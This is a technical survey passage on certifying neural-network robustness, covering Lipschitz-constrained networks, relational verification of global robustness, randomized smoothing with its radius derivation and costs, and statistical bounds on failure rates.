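| Pictures | Parameters | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
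| CIFAR-100 | 512 million | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 256 million | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

The two CIFAR networks were also trained on pictures made by an image generator. A network with 256 million parameters trained without these images reached 85.0 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 73.2 percent certified accuracy at 36/255. Enlarging it further without extra data raised accuracy but lowered certified accuracy. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5 percent to certified accuracy, so more data helps, but with diminishing returns.

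These radii are small. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers on a scale from 0 to 255, and changing every number by just 0.65 gives an L2 distance of 36/255. The L2 radius would have to be about 111/255 to cover every change of up to 2/255 per number. *LipNeXt* certifies 55.8 percent at 108/255, while the best of the interval-trained networks in the previous section reached 66 percent for changes of up to 2/255 per number. But the L2 certificate also covers some changes that the interval-trained network's certificate does not, such as changing a single number by 108.

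This approach had long performed poorly on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. At an L2 radius of 1, a separately trained *LipNeXt* network with 2 billion parameters certifies 22.4 percent of the photographs, compared with 14.2 percent for an earlier design with 51 million. In an experiment on 400 of the classes, making the layers four times as wide raised certified accuracy from 22.9 to 30.0 percent, while using four times as many layers, 128 instead of 32, raised it only from 26.2 to 26.8 percent.

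This approach is hard to apply to transformers because the products in attention make its slope grow without limit as the input gets larger. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, even among designs that replace attention with a Lipschitz substitute.

### Two copies verified as one

Unless a network has a small built-in Lipschitz constant, verifying its global robustness requires a verifier that can reason about pairs of inputs. A single image can be a counterexample to local robustness because the required class is known in advance. Global robustness fixes no class, so a counterexample consists of two nearby inputs whose outputs disagree. A condition that compares several runs of the same program is called a hyperproperty. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) expresses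 global robustness, Lipschitz continuity, monotonicity and a form of fairness as hyperproperties.

Existing verifiers check properties of single runs, but self-composition turns a pair of runs into one. Boetius and Leue place two copies of the network side by side. A small network in front takes an input x and an alteration t, and passes x to one copy and x + t, clipped to the permitted range, to the other. Another small network at the end combines the two outputs into a number that is negative exactly when they violate the condition. The weights of these small networks are derived from the definition rather than trained, and they represent it exactly. The result is a single network with a single property, which an ordinary verifier can check.

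The construction hardly changes the theoretical difficulty. The problem stays in coNP, because two copies of a piecewise linear network form a larger one and Wurm's proof covers networks of any size. In practice, verification takes much more computation. A network with 300 ReLU units becomes one with 600, which squares the maximum number of on/off patterns. Verification must also cover the whole input space instead of a small box around one picture, which leaves far more units unstable.

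The bounds also become looser if the verifier treats the copies separately, because it loses the information that their inputs are close. Suppose two copies of the original one-input network receive x and x′, both between −1 and 1 and at most 0.1 apart. Each margin lies between 0.5 and 1, so subtracting one range from the other gives a difference of up to 0.5, while the true maximum is 0.1.

A better method tracks the differences between the two copies through the network. The difference between two ReLU outputs lies between zero and the difference between their inputs. In the example, a and b each differ by at most 0.1 between the copies, so a − b differs by at most 0.2. If the verifier considers x ≥ x′ and x ≤ x′ separately, the differences in a and b have the same sign in each case and partly cancel, which lowers the bound to the exact value of 0.1.

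Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, apply this idea in a program called SABRE. They define global robustness as a limit on how far an output can change between two inputs within ε of each other. Because this definition does not involve classes, it needs no exception at the decision boundary. If the limit holds, a change of up to ε cannot alter the class of any input whose margin is more than twice the limit.

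SABRE uses branch and bound, but it splits on which of two runs gives a unit the larger input rather than on whether the unit is on or off. On 817 problems involving aircraft controllers, digits, small photographs and traffic signs, it solved more in less time than methods that split single units. It is incomplete because knowing which run has the larger input does not determine the exact difference between the ReLU outputs.

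### How far global verification reaches

VHAGaR, the verifier of Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, encodes the search for the smallest safe margin as a mixed-integer program and tightens lower and upper bounds on that margin. Every successful attack on a confident input raises the lower bound, while proofs reduce the upper bound. It reduces computation by identifying dependencies between values in the network's runs on the original and altered inputs. For example, if an alteration blackens a small square, a first-layer unit that receives none of those pixels has the same value in both runs.

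They tested it on classifiers of digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, with a three-hour limit. The average gap between its bounds was 1.9, compared with 154.7 for the general-purpose verifier Marabou. This comparison is more informative than the figure of 1.9 alone, because the gaps are in units of the network's scores, and multiplying all the scores by ten would multiply the gap by ten without changing any decision.

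In one case, VHAGaR found the exact minimum margin by which a digit-recognition network must favor 2 to guarantee that blackening the central 3-by-3 square of the image cannot change the classification to 3. Marabou's upper and lower bounds on this margin were still 86.6 apart after three hours. Estimates from sampled images were about a third of the true threshold, so anyone who relied on them would have considered many vulnerable inputs safe.

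TwoSafe, the program of Athavale and colleagues, represents inputs with zonotopes, in which different numbers can share unknowns. The difficulty is to represent all pairs of nearby inputs and no others. If x and x′ share all their unknowns, they are equal, and the proof covers no alterations. If they share none, they can be as far apart as the input range allows. For inputs between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, TwoSafe writes

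x = 0.5 + 0.45β₀ + 0.05β₁ and x′ = 0.5 + 0.45β₀ + 0.05β₂.

The shared unknown β₀ moves both inputs together, and the other two can separate them by at most 0.1. If the program split the inputs at 0.5 and checked each half separately, it would never compare 0.49 with 0.51. TwoSafe therefore splits the range of an unknown instead, which leaves enough overlap between the parts to keep every pair together in at least one of them.

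The earlier method for confidence-based robustness had handled networks with up to 15 ReLU units. For each condition, the table lists the lowest confidence threshold, among those Athavale and colleagues tried, at which TwoSafe proved the condition within two hours, and how long the proof took.

| Network | Inputs | ReLU units | ε | Asymmetric condition | Symmetric condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
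| Bar-exam results | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 60%, 1.5 s | 60%, 2.0 s |
| Particle types at CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 90%, 0.7 s | 80%, 58 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 70%, 6,742 s | 60%, 6,914 s |
| Human activity from sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 60%, 1.4 s | 60%, 11 s |
| Human activity from sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 99%, 2.5 s | 90%, 11 s |

The activity network has the most inputs and units but was among the easiest to verify. Its training had penalised large weights, and TwoSafe needed no splitting for any of the cases it proved. The network fails the symmetric condition at 60 percent when ε = 0.01, which is 1/200 of each sensor's range, and TwoSafe found a counterexample in 11 seconds. ACAS Xu has only five inputs but is the deepest network in the table, with six hidden layers, and it needed 168,798 splits for the symmetric condition at 60 percent.

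The ACAS Xu result is weaker than the word "global" suggests, because the proof covers only a box in which two inputs vary by 1.0 and the other three by at most 0.08. The proof may also be vacuous. TwoSafe checks whether any input reaches the required confidence, and it found one for every network except ACAS Xu. If the box contains no such input, the condition is true for the same reason as in the two-class network with ε = 0.3, and the proof, which took nearly two hours to compute, guarantees nothing. Finding one sufficiently confident input in the box would rule this out.

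## Certificates from adding random noise

The methods described so far all work with a network's weights. Randomised smoothing only requires running the classifier, so it applies to ordinary networks far too large for α,β-CROWN. It uses the given classifier to build a second one whose answers cannot change abruptly, but it does not prove anything about the original.

The given classifier f is called the base classifier. For an input x, add to each number an independent random amount from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise level. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f returns most often for such noisy copies:

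g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + noise) = c).

If f answers "cat" for 90 percent of the noisy copies of a picture, g answers "cat". An attacker who alters the picture slightly also shifts the cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds overlap so much that the share of "cat" answers cannot fall far below 90 percent. PixelDP had already used this idea to certify an ImageNet classifier, but the radius it certified was smaller than necessary. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that the argument supports.

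### Deriving the radius

Suppose f classifies a share p of the noisy copies of x as "cat", and an attacker changes x to x + δ. The guarantee must hold for every such f, so the proof uses the one that classifies the smallest possible share of the noisy copies of x + δ as "cat".

Each noisy picture z has one probability density in the cloud around x and another in the cloud around x + δ. The second divided by the first is

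exp(δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/2σ²),

which depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ, and rises with that distance. The worst function therefore answers "cat" on the near side, where the ratio is low, and something else on the far side. Its boundary is flat and perpendicular to δ. (Statisticians know this argument as the Neyman–Pearson lemma.)

In the direction of δ the noise is an ordinary one-dimensional Gaussian. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The flat boundary must lie at a distance σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from x to leave the share p on the near side. The alteration moves the cloud towards it by ‖δ‖, and the share falls to

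Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This stays above one half, and "cat" stays the most frequent answer, as long as ‖δ‖ is less than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is 0.64. An alteration of size 0.3 leaves "cat" with at least 75 percent of the votes, and one of size 0.64 could reduce its share to 50 percent.

The general theorem also uses q, an upper bound on the probability of each other class, and gives the radius R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). If "cat" has 60 percent and no other class has more than 10 percent, the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.38. Without separate bounds on the other classes, q would have to be 40 percent and the radius would be 0.13.

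Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius follows from these probabilities alone. For any alteration δ larger than R, some base classifier has the same probabilities at x but a different smoothed answer at x + δ. The radius is exact when the base classifier has a flat boundary, as does the two-class network of the previous section, whose boundary is at −0.25. At x = −0.75 with σ = 0.5, the winning class gets Φ(1), or 84 percent, of the votes, which gives a radius of 0.5, the true distance to the boundary. The Lipschitz bound certified only 0.25 at that point.

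Gaussian noise gives guarantees against alterations measured in the L2 norm. Other kinds of noise suit other alterations, such as the flipped training labels in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020).

### The certificate belongs to the smoothed classifier

The theorem does not establish whether f itself is robust. Suppose f takes a single number x and returns "dog" when x is between −0.001 and 0.001 and "cat" otherwise. At x = 0 it returns "dog", and a change of just over 0.001 alters the result. With σ = 0.5, only about 0.16 percent of noisy copies of x = 0 fall in that interval, so g returns "cat" there with a certified radius of almost 1.5. The certificate for g therefore provides no guarantee if f is deployed instead.

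Each answer from g requires running f many times, and f must be able to classify very noisy pictures. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical L2 length of about 194, roughly 300 times the radius of 0.64. Ordinary training does not include such pictures. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, report that smoothing at this noise level gave an ImageNet accuracy of 0.4 percent with an ordinarily trained base classifier and 56.5 percent with one trained on noisy pictures.

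### Sampling, certifying and abstaining

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their procedure, CERTIFY, has four steps:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and choose the most frequent class.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Calculate a lower bound on its true probability that holds with 99.9 percent confidence.
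4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the class and the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The fresh copies matter because a class chosen for its high count in one sample tends to look more probable in that sample than it is. If 90,300 of the 100,000 copies are classified as "cat", the lower bound is 0.900, and at σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.64. If 903 of 1,000 copies are, the observed share is the same, but the bound falls to about 0.87 and the radius to under 0.57.

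Even if all n samples agree, the lower bound on the winning class's probability is only 0.001^(1/n), which is 0.99993 for 100,000 samples. This caps the certified radius at about 3.8σ, even for a classifier that gives the same answer everywhere. The cap is 3.2σ with 10,000 samples, and reaching 5σ would take about 24 million. A plot of certified accuracy against radius therefore drops abruptly to zero at the cap.

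Probability enters this method both in the definition of the smoothed classifier and in the reliability of the certificate. The most probable class at a given input is fixed, and a correct certificate covers *every* alteration smaller than R, including one chosen by an attacker who knows f and σ. The failure-rate bounds in the next section, by contrast, allow a small share of alterations to succeed. But an unlucky sample can make the estimate of p too high, and CERTIFY then returns a radius within which g is not robust. At 99.9 percent confidence, this happens in at most one run in a thousand on average. The procedure is therefore not strictly sound, though its user can make errors as rare as desired by drawing more samples. This error bound no longer holds if the user reruns the procedure until it returns a certificate.

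A second procedure, PREDICT, is much faster because it gives no radius and takes a smaller sample. It returns the leading class if its lead is too large to be plausibly due to chance, and otherwise abstains. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12 percent of pictures with 100 samples and on 1 percent with 10,000. An attacker can raise these rates with alterations just inside the certified radius, which may leave the right class with barely more than half the votes. PREDICT will then often abstain. For a system that must act on every picture, such as one that steers a car, an abstention may be as harmful as an error.

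### ImageNet from 2019 to 2026

In 2019 Cohen and colleagues certified 49 percent of ImageNet test pictures at an L2 radius of 0.5, compared with 16 percent for PixelDP. A radius of 1 allows a change of 255 to one pixel value, or of 8 to each of a thousand. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture, so accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 67 percent at σ = 0.25 to 44 percent at σ = 1.

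For three years researchers mainly improved the training of the base classifier. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) instead put a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The denoiser was a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove Gaussian noise. The theorem assumes nothing about f, so it still applies when f is the denoiser and classifier together. The denoiser had 552 million parameters and the classifier had 305 million, and neither needed further training.

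Diffusion models normally remove noise in hundreds of small steps. Carlini and colleagues used a single step, which was faster and made the classifier more accurate. They argue that each further step adds a little new noise, and so can only destroy information about the original picture.

The gain was largest at small radii. With heavy noise, the denoiser may produce a clean-looking picture of the wrong thing. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, 2025) show that the denoised picture equals the original plus a multiple of the error in the denoiser's estimate of the noise. They search for noise that makes this error as misleading as possible and train the classifier on the resulting pictures.

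In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) train a single network to classify noisy pictures directly. They train it to form similar internal representations of pictures at neighbouring noise levels. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet in percent.

| Method | Pictures tested | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
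| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 500 | 49 | 37 | 19 | 12 |
| Best specially trained classifiers before 2022 | varies | 57 | 44.6 | 30.4 | 23.4 |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 1,000 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | 500 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 32.6 | – |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 100 | 74 | 64 | 40 | 29 |

The last row has the highest figures but covers only 100 pictures, so its 74 percent has a margin of error of almost 9 points and is not clearly better than 71.1. The improvement at radius 3 is more convincing. These certificates used 10,000 samples, and at σ = 1, certifying a radius of 3 allows at most three of them to be classified differently. With 100,000 samples, about 100 could be, so the true figure could be higher.

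Even the earlier of these results are far above those of deterministic methods on ImageNet, where *LipNeXt* certified 22.4 percent at radius 1. But *LipNeXt* needs only one run per picture, and its certificates involve no sampling error.

### Cheaper certificates

Certifying one ImageNet picture took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues calculate in *RRISE* (2026) that 50,000 pictures would take over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor at that speed. Denoisers add to the time. DensePure, which denoises each noisy copy several times and takes a vote, needed 52 minutes per picture in tests by Lei and colleagues and certified 64.6 percent at radius 0.5. A version of their own network certified 62.6 percent in 6 seconds per picture. Voting may also reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), going from one vote to five lowered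 it but raised certified accuracy.

A certification procedure can save time without weakening its guarantee if it stops sampling as soon as there are enough votes to decide the result, provided that its confidence bounds account for repeated checking. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, one such method cut the time per ImageNet image from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds, with practically the same certified accuracy.

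Methods that save more computation have so far given a weaker guarantee. Park and colleagues train a surrogate network to predict the result of the noisy votes in a single run. They use separate calibration pictures to measure how far its predictions are too high, then subtract a fixed allowance from all later predictions. If the surrogate predicts 0.95 and the allowance is 0.05, the radius at σ = 0.5 is again 0.64. Certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of that from ordinary sampling, and it took about 100,000 queries to save as much computation as the extra training used.

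However, the confidence level now describes an average over pictures. The surrogate could be wrong about the same unusual picture every time, and drawing a fresh sample would not correct it. The calibration also assumes that new pictures come from the same source as the calibration pictures, which is not true of pictures an attacker has altered. The certified radius applies to g, but the deployed system returns the surrogate's answers, which may differ from g's elsewhere in the ball.

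*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) does allow for altered inputs. It replaces the certificate with a fast test, calibrated so that, on average, at most 5 percent of future inputs both pass the test and have a prediction changed by an attacker. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, full sampling certified 70 percent of pictures with 2,000 runs each. The fast test approved 56 percent with 51 runs each, 50 of them to choose the label. Since 5 is about 9 percent of 56, up to about 9 percent of the approvals could be wrong without breaking the guarantee, and they could all fall in one class. Such a guarantee is hardly strong enough for a medical device, though it may be for a photo service.

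Lin and colleagues' method is also faster, but its certificates are doubtful. It treats the network as linear around the picture, calculates how noise would affect the scores, and samples from that approximate distribution. The confidence bound covers the sampling error but not the approximation error, which is likely to be large when the noise is hundreds of times longer than the radius. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, they reported an accuracy of 8.4 percent for ordinary smoothing at σ = 0.5 and 85.4 percent for the new method. A classifier that is usually wrong under real noise cannot have a high certified accuracy, so the higher figure must be the accuracy of the approximation rather than of the smoothed network.

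### Choosing the noise for each picture

A single noise level suits some pictures badly. With σ = 0.25, no radius above 0.95 can be certified from 100,000 samples, while σ = 1 makes many pictures unrecognisable. Choosing σ separately for each picture to avoid this can invalidate the proof, because the theorem compares g at x with the same g at x + δ. If the system chooses σ = 0.5 for the original picture and 0.25 for the altered one, it is using two different smoothed classifiers.

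*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) proposes noise that varies between pixels and between pictures. When certifying a clean picture's neighbours, it keeps the noise chosen for the clean picture. This makes the mathematics valid, but a deployed system receives only the altered picture and cannot determine which noise would have been chosen for the clean one.

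*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) solves the problem by smoothing the choice of σ as well. One smoothed classifier picks the noise level and certifies a radius within which that choice stays the same. A second classifies the picture using that noise level and certifies its own radius. The smaller radius is valid for the whole system, with an error probability of at most the sum of the two classifiers' error probabilities. The method took about 60 percent more computation than ordinary smoothing. On ImageNet, its relative improvement over earlier methods was 8.6 percent at radius 0.5 and 17.1 percent at radius 1.

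### Per-pixel bounds in high dimension

An L2 certificate also implies a guarantee in L∞. If each of d numbers changes by ε, the L2 distance is ε√d. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) notes that the L∞ radius is therefore the L2 radius divided by √d. For ImageNet, √d is 388, so an L2 radius of 0.64 covers changes of only 0.4/255 to each number. Covering 8/255 would take an L2 radius of 12.2. Because the certified radius is capped at 3.8σ, the noise level σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the difference between black and white.

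Other noise distributions do not solve this problem. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that the certifiable L∞ radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d for a broad class of distributions that add independent noise to each pixel. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that if a noise distribution guarantees a given L∞ radius for all base classifiers, its standard deviation in nearly every pixel must grow in proportion to √d. They conclude that the noise will eventually obscure the image as d grows.

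Cohen and colleagues answered part of this by pointing out that larger pictures tolerate more noise. Averaging each block of 4 by 4 pixels turns a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into one of 56 by 56 and divides the noise level σ by four. If the object is still recognisable at the smaller size, σ = 2 in the large picture does no more harm than σ = 0.5 in the small one. The L2 radius can then grow as fast as √d, and the per-pixel radius need not shrink. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites an upper limit on the L2 radius that likewise grows with the noise level. The limit is 5/√d times a typical length of the noise, which is about σ√d for Gaussian noise, so it comes to roughly 5σ in any dimension.

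Higher resolution thus hurts smoothing less than the theorems suggest, but smoothing is still weak against large per-pixel changes in small pictures. On CIFAR-10, a change of 2/255 per number corresponds to an L2 radius of 0.43. After fine-tuning, Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5 percent at radius 0.5, about the same as the best interval-trained network at 2/255. However, their classifier had learned from many additional pictures. A change of 8/255 corresponds to a radius of 1.74, and even at radius 1 the method of Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 46.6 percent.

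The impossibility results apply to certificates that must hold for every base classifier that fits the observed votes, including the worst one, which has a flat boundary. A certificate can do better if it uses more information about the actual classifier. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* describes two such attempts. Double sampling also counts votes under a second noise distribution, which rules out some of the worst cases. Other methods first reduce the picture to fewer dimensions.

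## Bounds on how often a classifier fails

The certificates described so far cover every alteration within a radius, even if only one in a billion would do harm. Someone who runs a parcel-sorting machine may only need to know that it missorts fewer than one parcel in a million. A failure rate like this can measure robustness, as the chance that a random alteration changes the class, or ordinary errors, as the share of pictures that get the wrong label. To bound the error rate, people only have to label a random sample of pictures, so they don't need a formula for what a cat looks like.

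### Probabilistic robustness

Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, defines the probabilistic robustness of an input x as the probability that a randomly altered version x′ gets the same class as x. The definition needs a distribution of alterations, such as uniform noise of up to ε in each pixel. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) introduced a measure for the whole population, which averages this probability over randomly drawn inputs.

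The two-class network used earlier, with margin 0.25 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 0.5), changes class at x = −0.25. If alterations are uniform within 0.1 of the input, a quarter of them cross this boundary at x = −0.30, so the probabilistic robustness there is 75 percent. At x = −0.40 it is 100 percent. If the inputs are also uniform between −1 and 1, the average robustness is 97.5 percent.

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, define the property over a population of pairs. With f(x) for the list of outputs, L for a Lipschitz constant and r for the tolerated failure rate, they require

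P( ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖, given that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − r,

where x and x′ are two independent draws from the distribution of inputs. Unlike the plain form of global robustness, this definition tolerates pairs that straddle the decision boundary, as long as they are rare.

It works better for inputs with few dimensions than for pictures, because two independently drawn pictures are almost never close. If all 784 pixels were independent and uniform between 0 and 1, two pictures would agree to within 0.1 in every pixel with probability 0.19⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻⁵⁶⁵. Real photographs are less random, but they still don't come within 0.1 of each other in every pixel unless they are near-duplicates. Zhao's definition avoids this problem by drawing the alterations around each input.

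Mangal and colleagues check their property by using self-composition and working backwards from a violation to a set of regions that contains every violating pair. They then sample only inside those regions and correct for this restriction. They were still implementing the algorithm in 2019.

### What random draws miss

High probabilistic robustness is almost no evidence of robustness to attacks. Suppose the margin is the earlier weighted sum of 784 pixels, with weights of w or −w, and equals 392εw for some picture. An attacker can make the margin negative, and so change the classification, by shifting every pixel by slightly more than ε/2 in the right direction. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that a sum of independent bounded random numbers strays far from its mean, shows that independent uniform changes between −ε and ε make the margin negative with a probability of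 at most e⁻⁹⁸, which is less than 10⁻⁴². Any practical number of random tests would almost certainly miss this failure.

A verifier reports "not robust" both for a network that fails on one alteration in ten and for one that fails on one in 10⁴⁰. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) criticize worst-case verification for this reason in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. They give the example of a self-driving car's object classifier, which nobody will train to be perfectly robust, though the manufacturer still has to decide whether it is safe enough to sell. They concede that their own measure, the probability that a random alteration causes a failure, may be the wrong one when there is an effective adversary, since the counterexamples may lie in a region that random draws hit with probability zero.

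### Adding up probabilities over boxes

Branch and bound can compute a failure rate as well as a worst case. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, split the input space into boxes and bound the network's output on each. If the property holds throughout a box, they add the box's probability to a lower bound on the probability of success. If it fails throughout, they subtract the box's probability from an upper bound, which starts at 1. They split the remaining boxes further, beginning with the most probable.

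Suppose the inputs of the two-class network are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and p is the probability that it returns the intended class. Between 0 and 1, both units are on and the margin is −0.25, so p is at most 0.5. Between −1 and −0.5, both units are off and the margin is 0.25, so p is at least 0.25. The interval from −0.5 to 0 contains both correctly and incorrectly classified inputs. Splitting it at −0.25 raises the lower bound to 0.375, which is the true value, and every further split halves the remaining gap between the bounds.

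These bounds hold with certainty, not just with high confidence, and they are valid whenever the user stops the program. Boetius and colleagues also prove that the bounds converge under mild conditions. But finding the exact rate is #P-complete, even with uniform inputs. Problems in #P ask how many solutions exist, which is at least as hard as deciding whether there is one.

Boetius and colleagues measured how often networks for ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, violate a safety property when the five inputs are drawn uniformly from the permitted box. The table compares their bounds with results from two earlier programs. ProVe_SLR computes the exact rate, and ε-ProVe gives an upper bound that holds with 99.9 percent confidence. All rates are percentages.

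| Network | Bounds after 10 seconds | Bounds after 1 hour | Exact rate (time) | ε-ProVe's upper bound (time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N4,3 | 0.17–2.92 | 1.12–1.75 | 1.43 (8 h 46 min) | 3.61 (65 s) |
| N4,9 | 0.00–3.31 | 0.08–0.29 | 0.15 (12 h 21 min) | 0.73 (20 s) |
| N5,8 | 0.90–4.13 | 1.97–2.57 | 2.20 (4 h 35 min) | 4.52 (57 s) |

The experiments ran on an ordinary desktop computer without a graphics processor, while the times for ProVe_SLR came from its developers, who had better hardware. In a second experiment, two of the inputs could vary by up to 5 percent of their range around 25 reference points, and the program bounded the probability of each of the five possible outputs. This took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an older program.

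The number of inputs limits the method far more than the size of the network. In a test on census data, where networks predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, the program handled up to seven inputs in less than 30 minutes. With eight inputs, which can take 2.4 billion combinations of values, it did not finish within the one-hour limit, although the network had only ten hidden units. With four inputs, it took hardly longer on networks of up to 10,000 units than on small ones. The larger networks were no better at the task, though, so their decision boundaries may have been just as simple. The method cannot handle a picture with 784 inputs. Verifiers for pictures split on hidden units instead of inputs, but the resulting regions are no longer boxes, and computing their probability takes a lot of computation.

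Probabilities like those calculated for the 784 weights are easier to get. Zhao describes PROVEN, a 2019 method that bounds a network's output by linear functions, as CROWN does, and then applies Hoeffding's inequality to those functions. PROVEN requires no sampling, but the result may be useless if the linear bounds are loose.

### Counting failures in random draws

Sampling can bound the failure rate of any classifier, whatever its size, as long as someone can draw inputs and recognise failures. If the failure rate is r, the chance that n independent draws all succeed is (1 − r)ⁿ. Suppose a classifier handles 10,000 draws without a failure. If its failure rate were 0.03 percent, the chance of this would be 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5 percent, and a higher failure rate would make it less likely. The failure rate is therefore at most 0.03 percent at 95 percent confidence, meaning that someone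 who always reasons this way will be wrong at most one time in twenty.

If a classifier makes no errors on n independent random draws from a distribution, its failure rate on that distribution is below about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. Ten thousand draws without a failure give a bound of 0.03 percent, and showing that failures are rarer than one in a million takes about three million. Whether 0.03 percent is good enough depends on the use. At that rate, a camera that classifies ten pictures a second could fail every five and a half minutes on average.

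The draws must also be independent. A computer can ensure this when it generates random noise around one picture. But ten thousand frames from a single drive are 17 minutes of video, and each frame is nearly the same as the one before, so they may contain no more information than a few dozen separate photographs.

### Estimating very rare failures

For failures that simple sampling would hardly ever hit, Webb and colleagues adapted multi-level splitting, a technique that goes back to work on particle physics in 1951. It breaks one very improbable event into a chain of moderately improbable ones:

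1. Draw 10,000 random alterations of an input and calculate the margin for each.
2. Keep the tenth with the lowest margins, and note the highest margin among them as the new level.
3. Copy these 1,000 until there are 10,000 again, and move each copy about at random, rejecting every move that would raise its margin above the level.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero.

Each round multiplies the estimate by 0.1. If the level is still positive after eight rounds, and 40 percent of the samples then have a margin of zero or less, the estimated failure rate is 0.1⁸ × 0.4, or four in a billion. The procedure would never end if no failures existed, so it stops and reports zero once the estimate falls below a chosen threshold.

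Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. A formal verifier can settle all 500 properties in this benchmark, and 172 of them have counterexamples. Splitting found a counterexample for each of the 172 and estimated a failure probability of zero for the other 328. Simple sampling with ten billion draws missed eight of the 172 and took about three minutes per property, while splitting typically took three seconds. On a network with about two million parameters that sorts small photographs into 100 classes, one splitting estimate took 5 to 15 minutes.

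They also measured how often a digit classifier failed during certified training for a radius of 0.1. Failures at a radius of 0.2 became rarer, but failures at 0.3 started to become more common after about 20 passes through the data.

When splitting finds a failure, the altered input is a counterexample that anyone can check. A report of zero is much weaker than the 3/n bound because it has no confidence level. The random moves in step 3 may never reach an isolated pocket of failures, and the user cannot tell whether they have. Splitting's agreement with the verifier on all 500 properties is good evidence for small networks with six inputs, but there was no verifier to compare with for the large network.

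Zhao lists 15 papers on estimating failure rates, nearly all about image classifiers, and noted in early 2025 that the field had no common benchmark. *PRBench* (2025) has since proposed one.

### Conformal guarantees for large networks

Conformal prediction uses past measurements to bound the next one. Suppose 99 measurements and one new one all come from the same source. The new one is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so with at least 95 percent probability it does not exceed the 95th smallest of the old ones. This holds for any distribution, provided the measurements are exchangeable, which means that every order of the 100 is equally likely.

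Classifiers usually use conformal prediction to return a set of labels that contains the right one with, say, 95 percent probability. *ConformalHDC* (2026) distinguishes a guarantee on average over all inputs from a stronger one that holds for each true label separately. The difference can be large. If 40 of every 1,000 patients are ill, a program that always returns "healthy" is right for 96 percent of patients but misses every ill patient.

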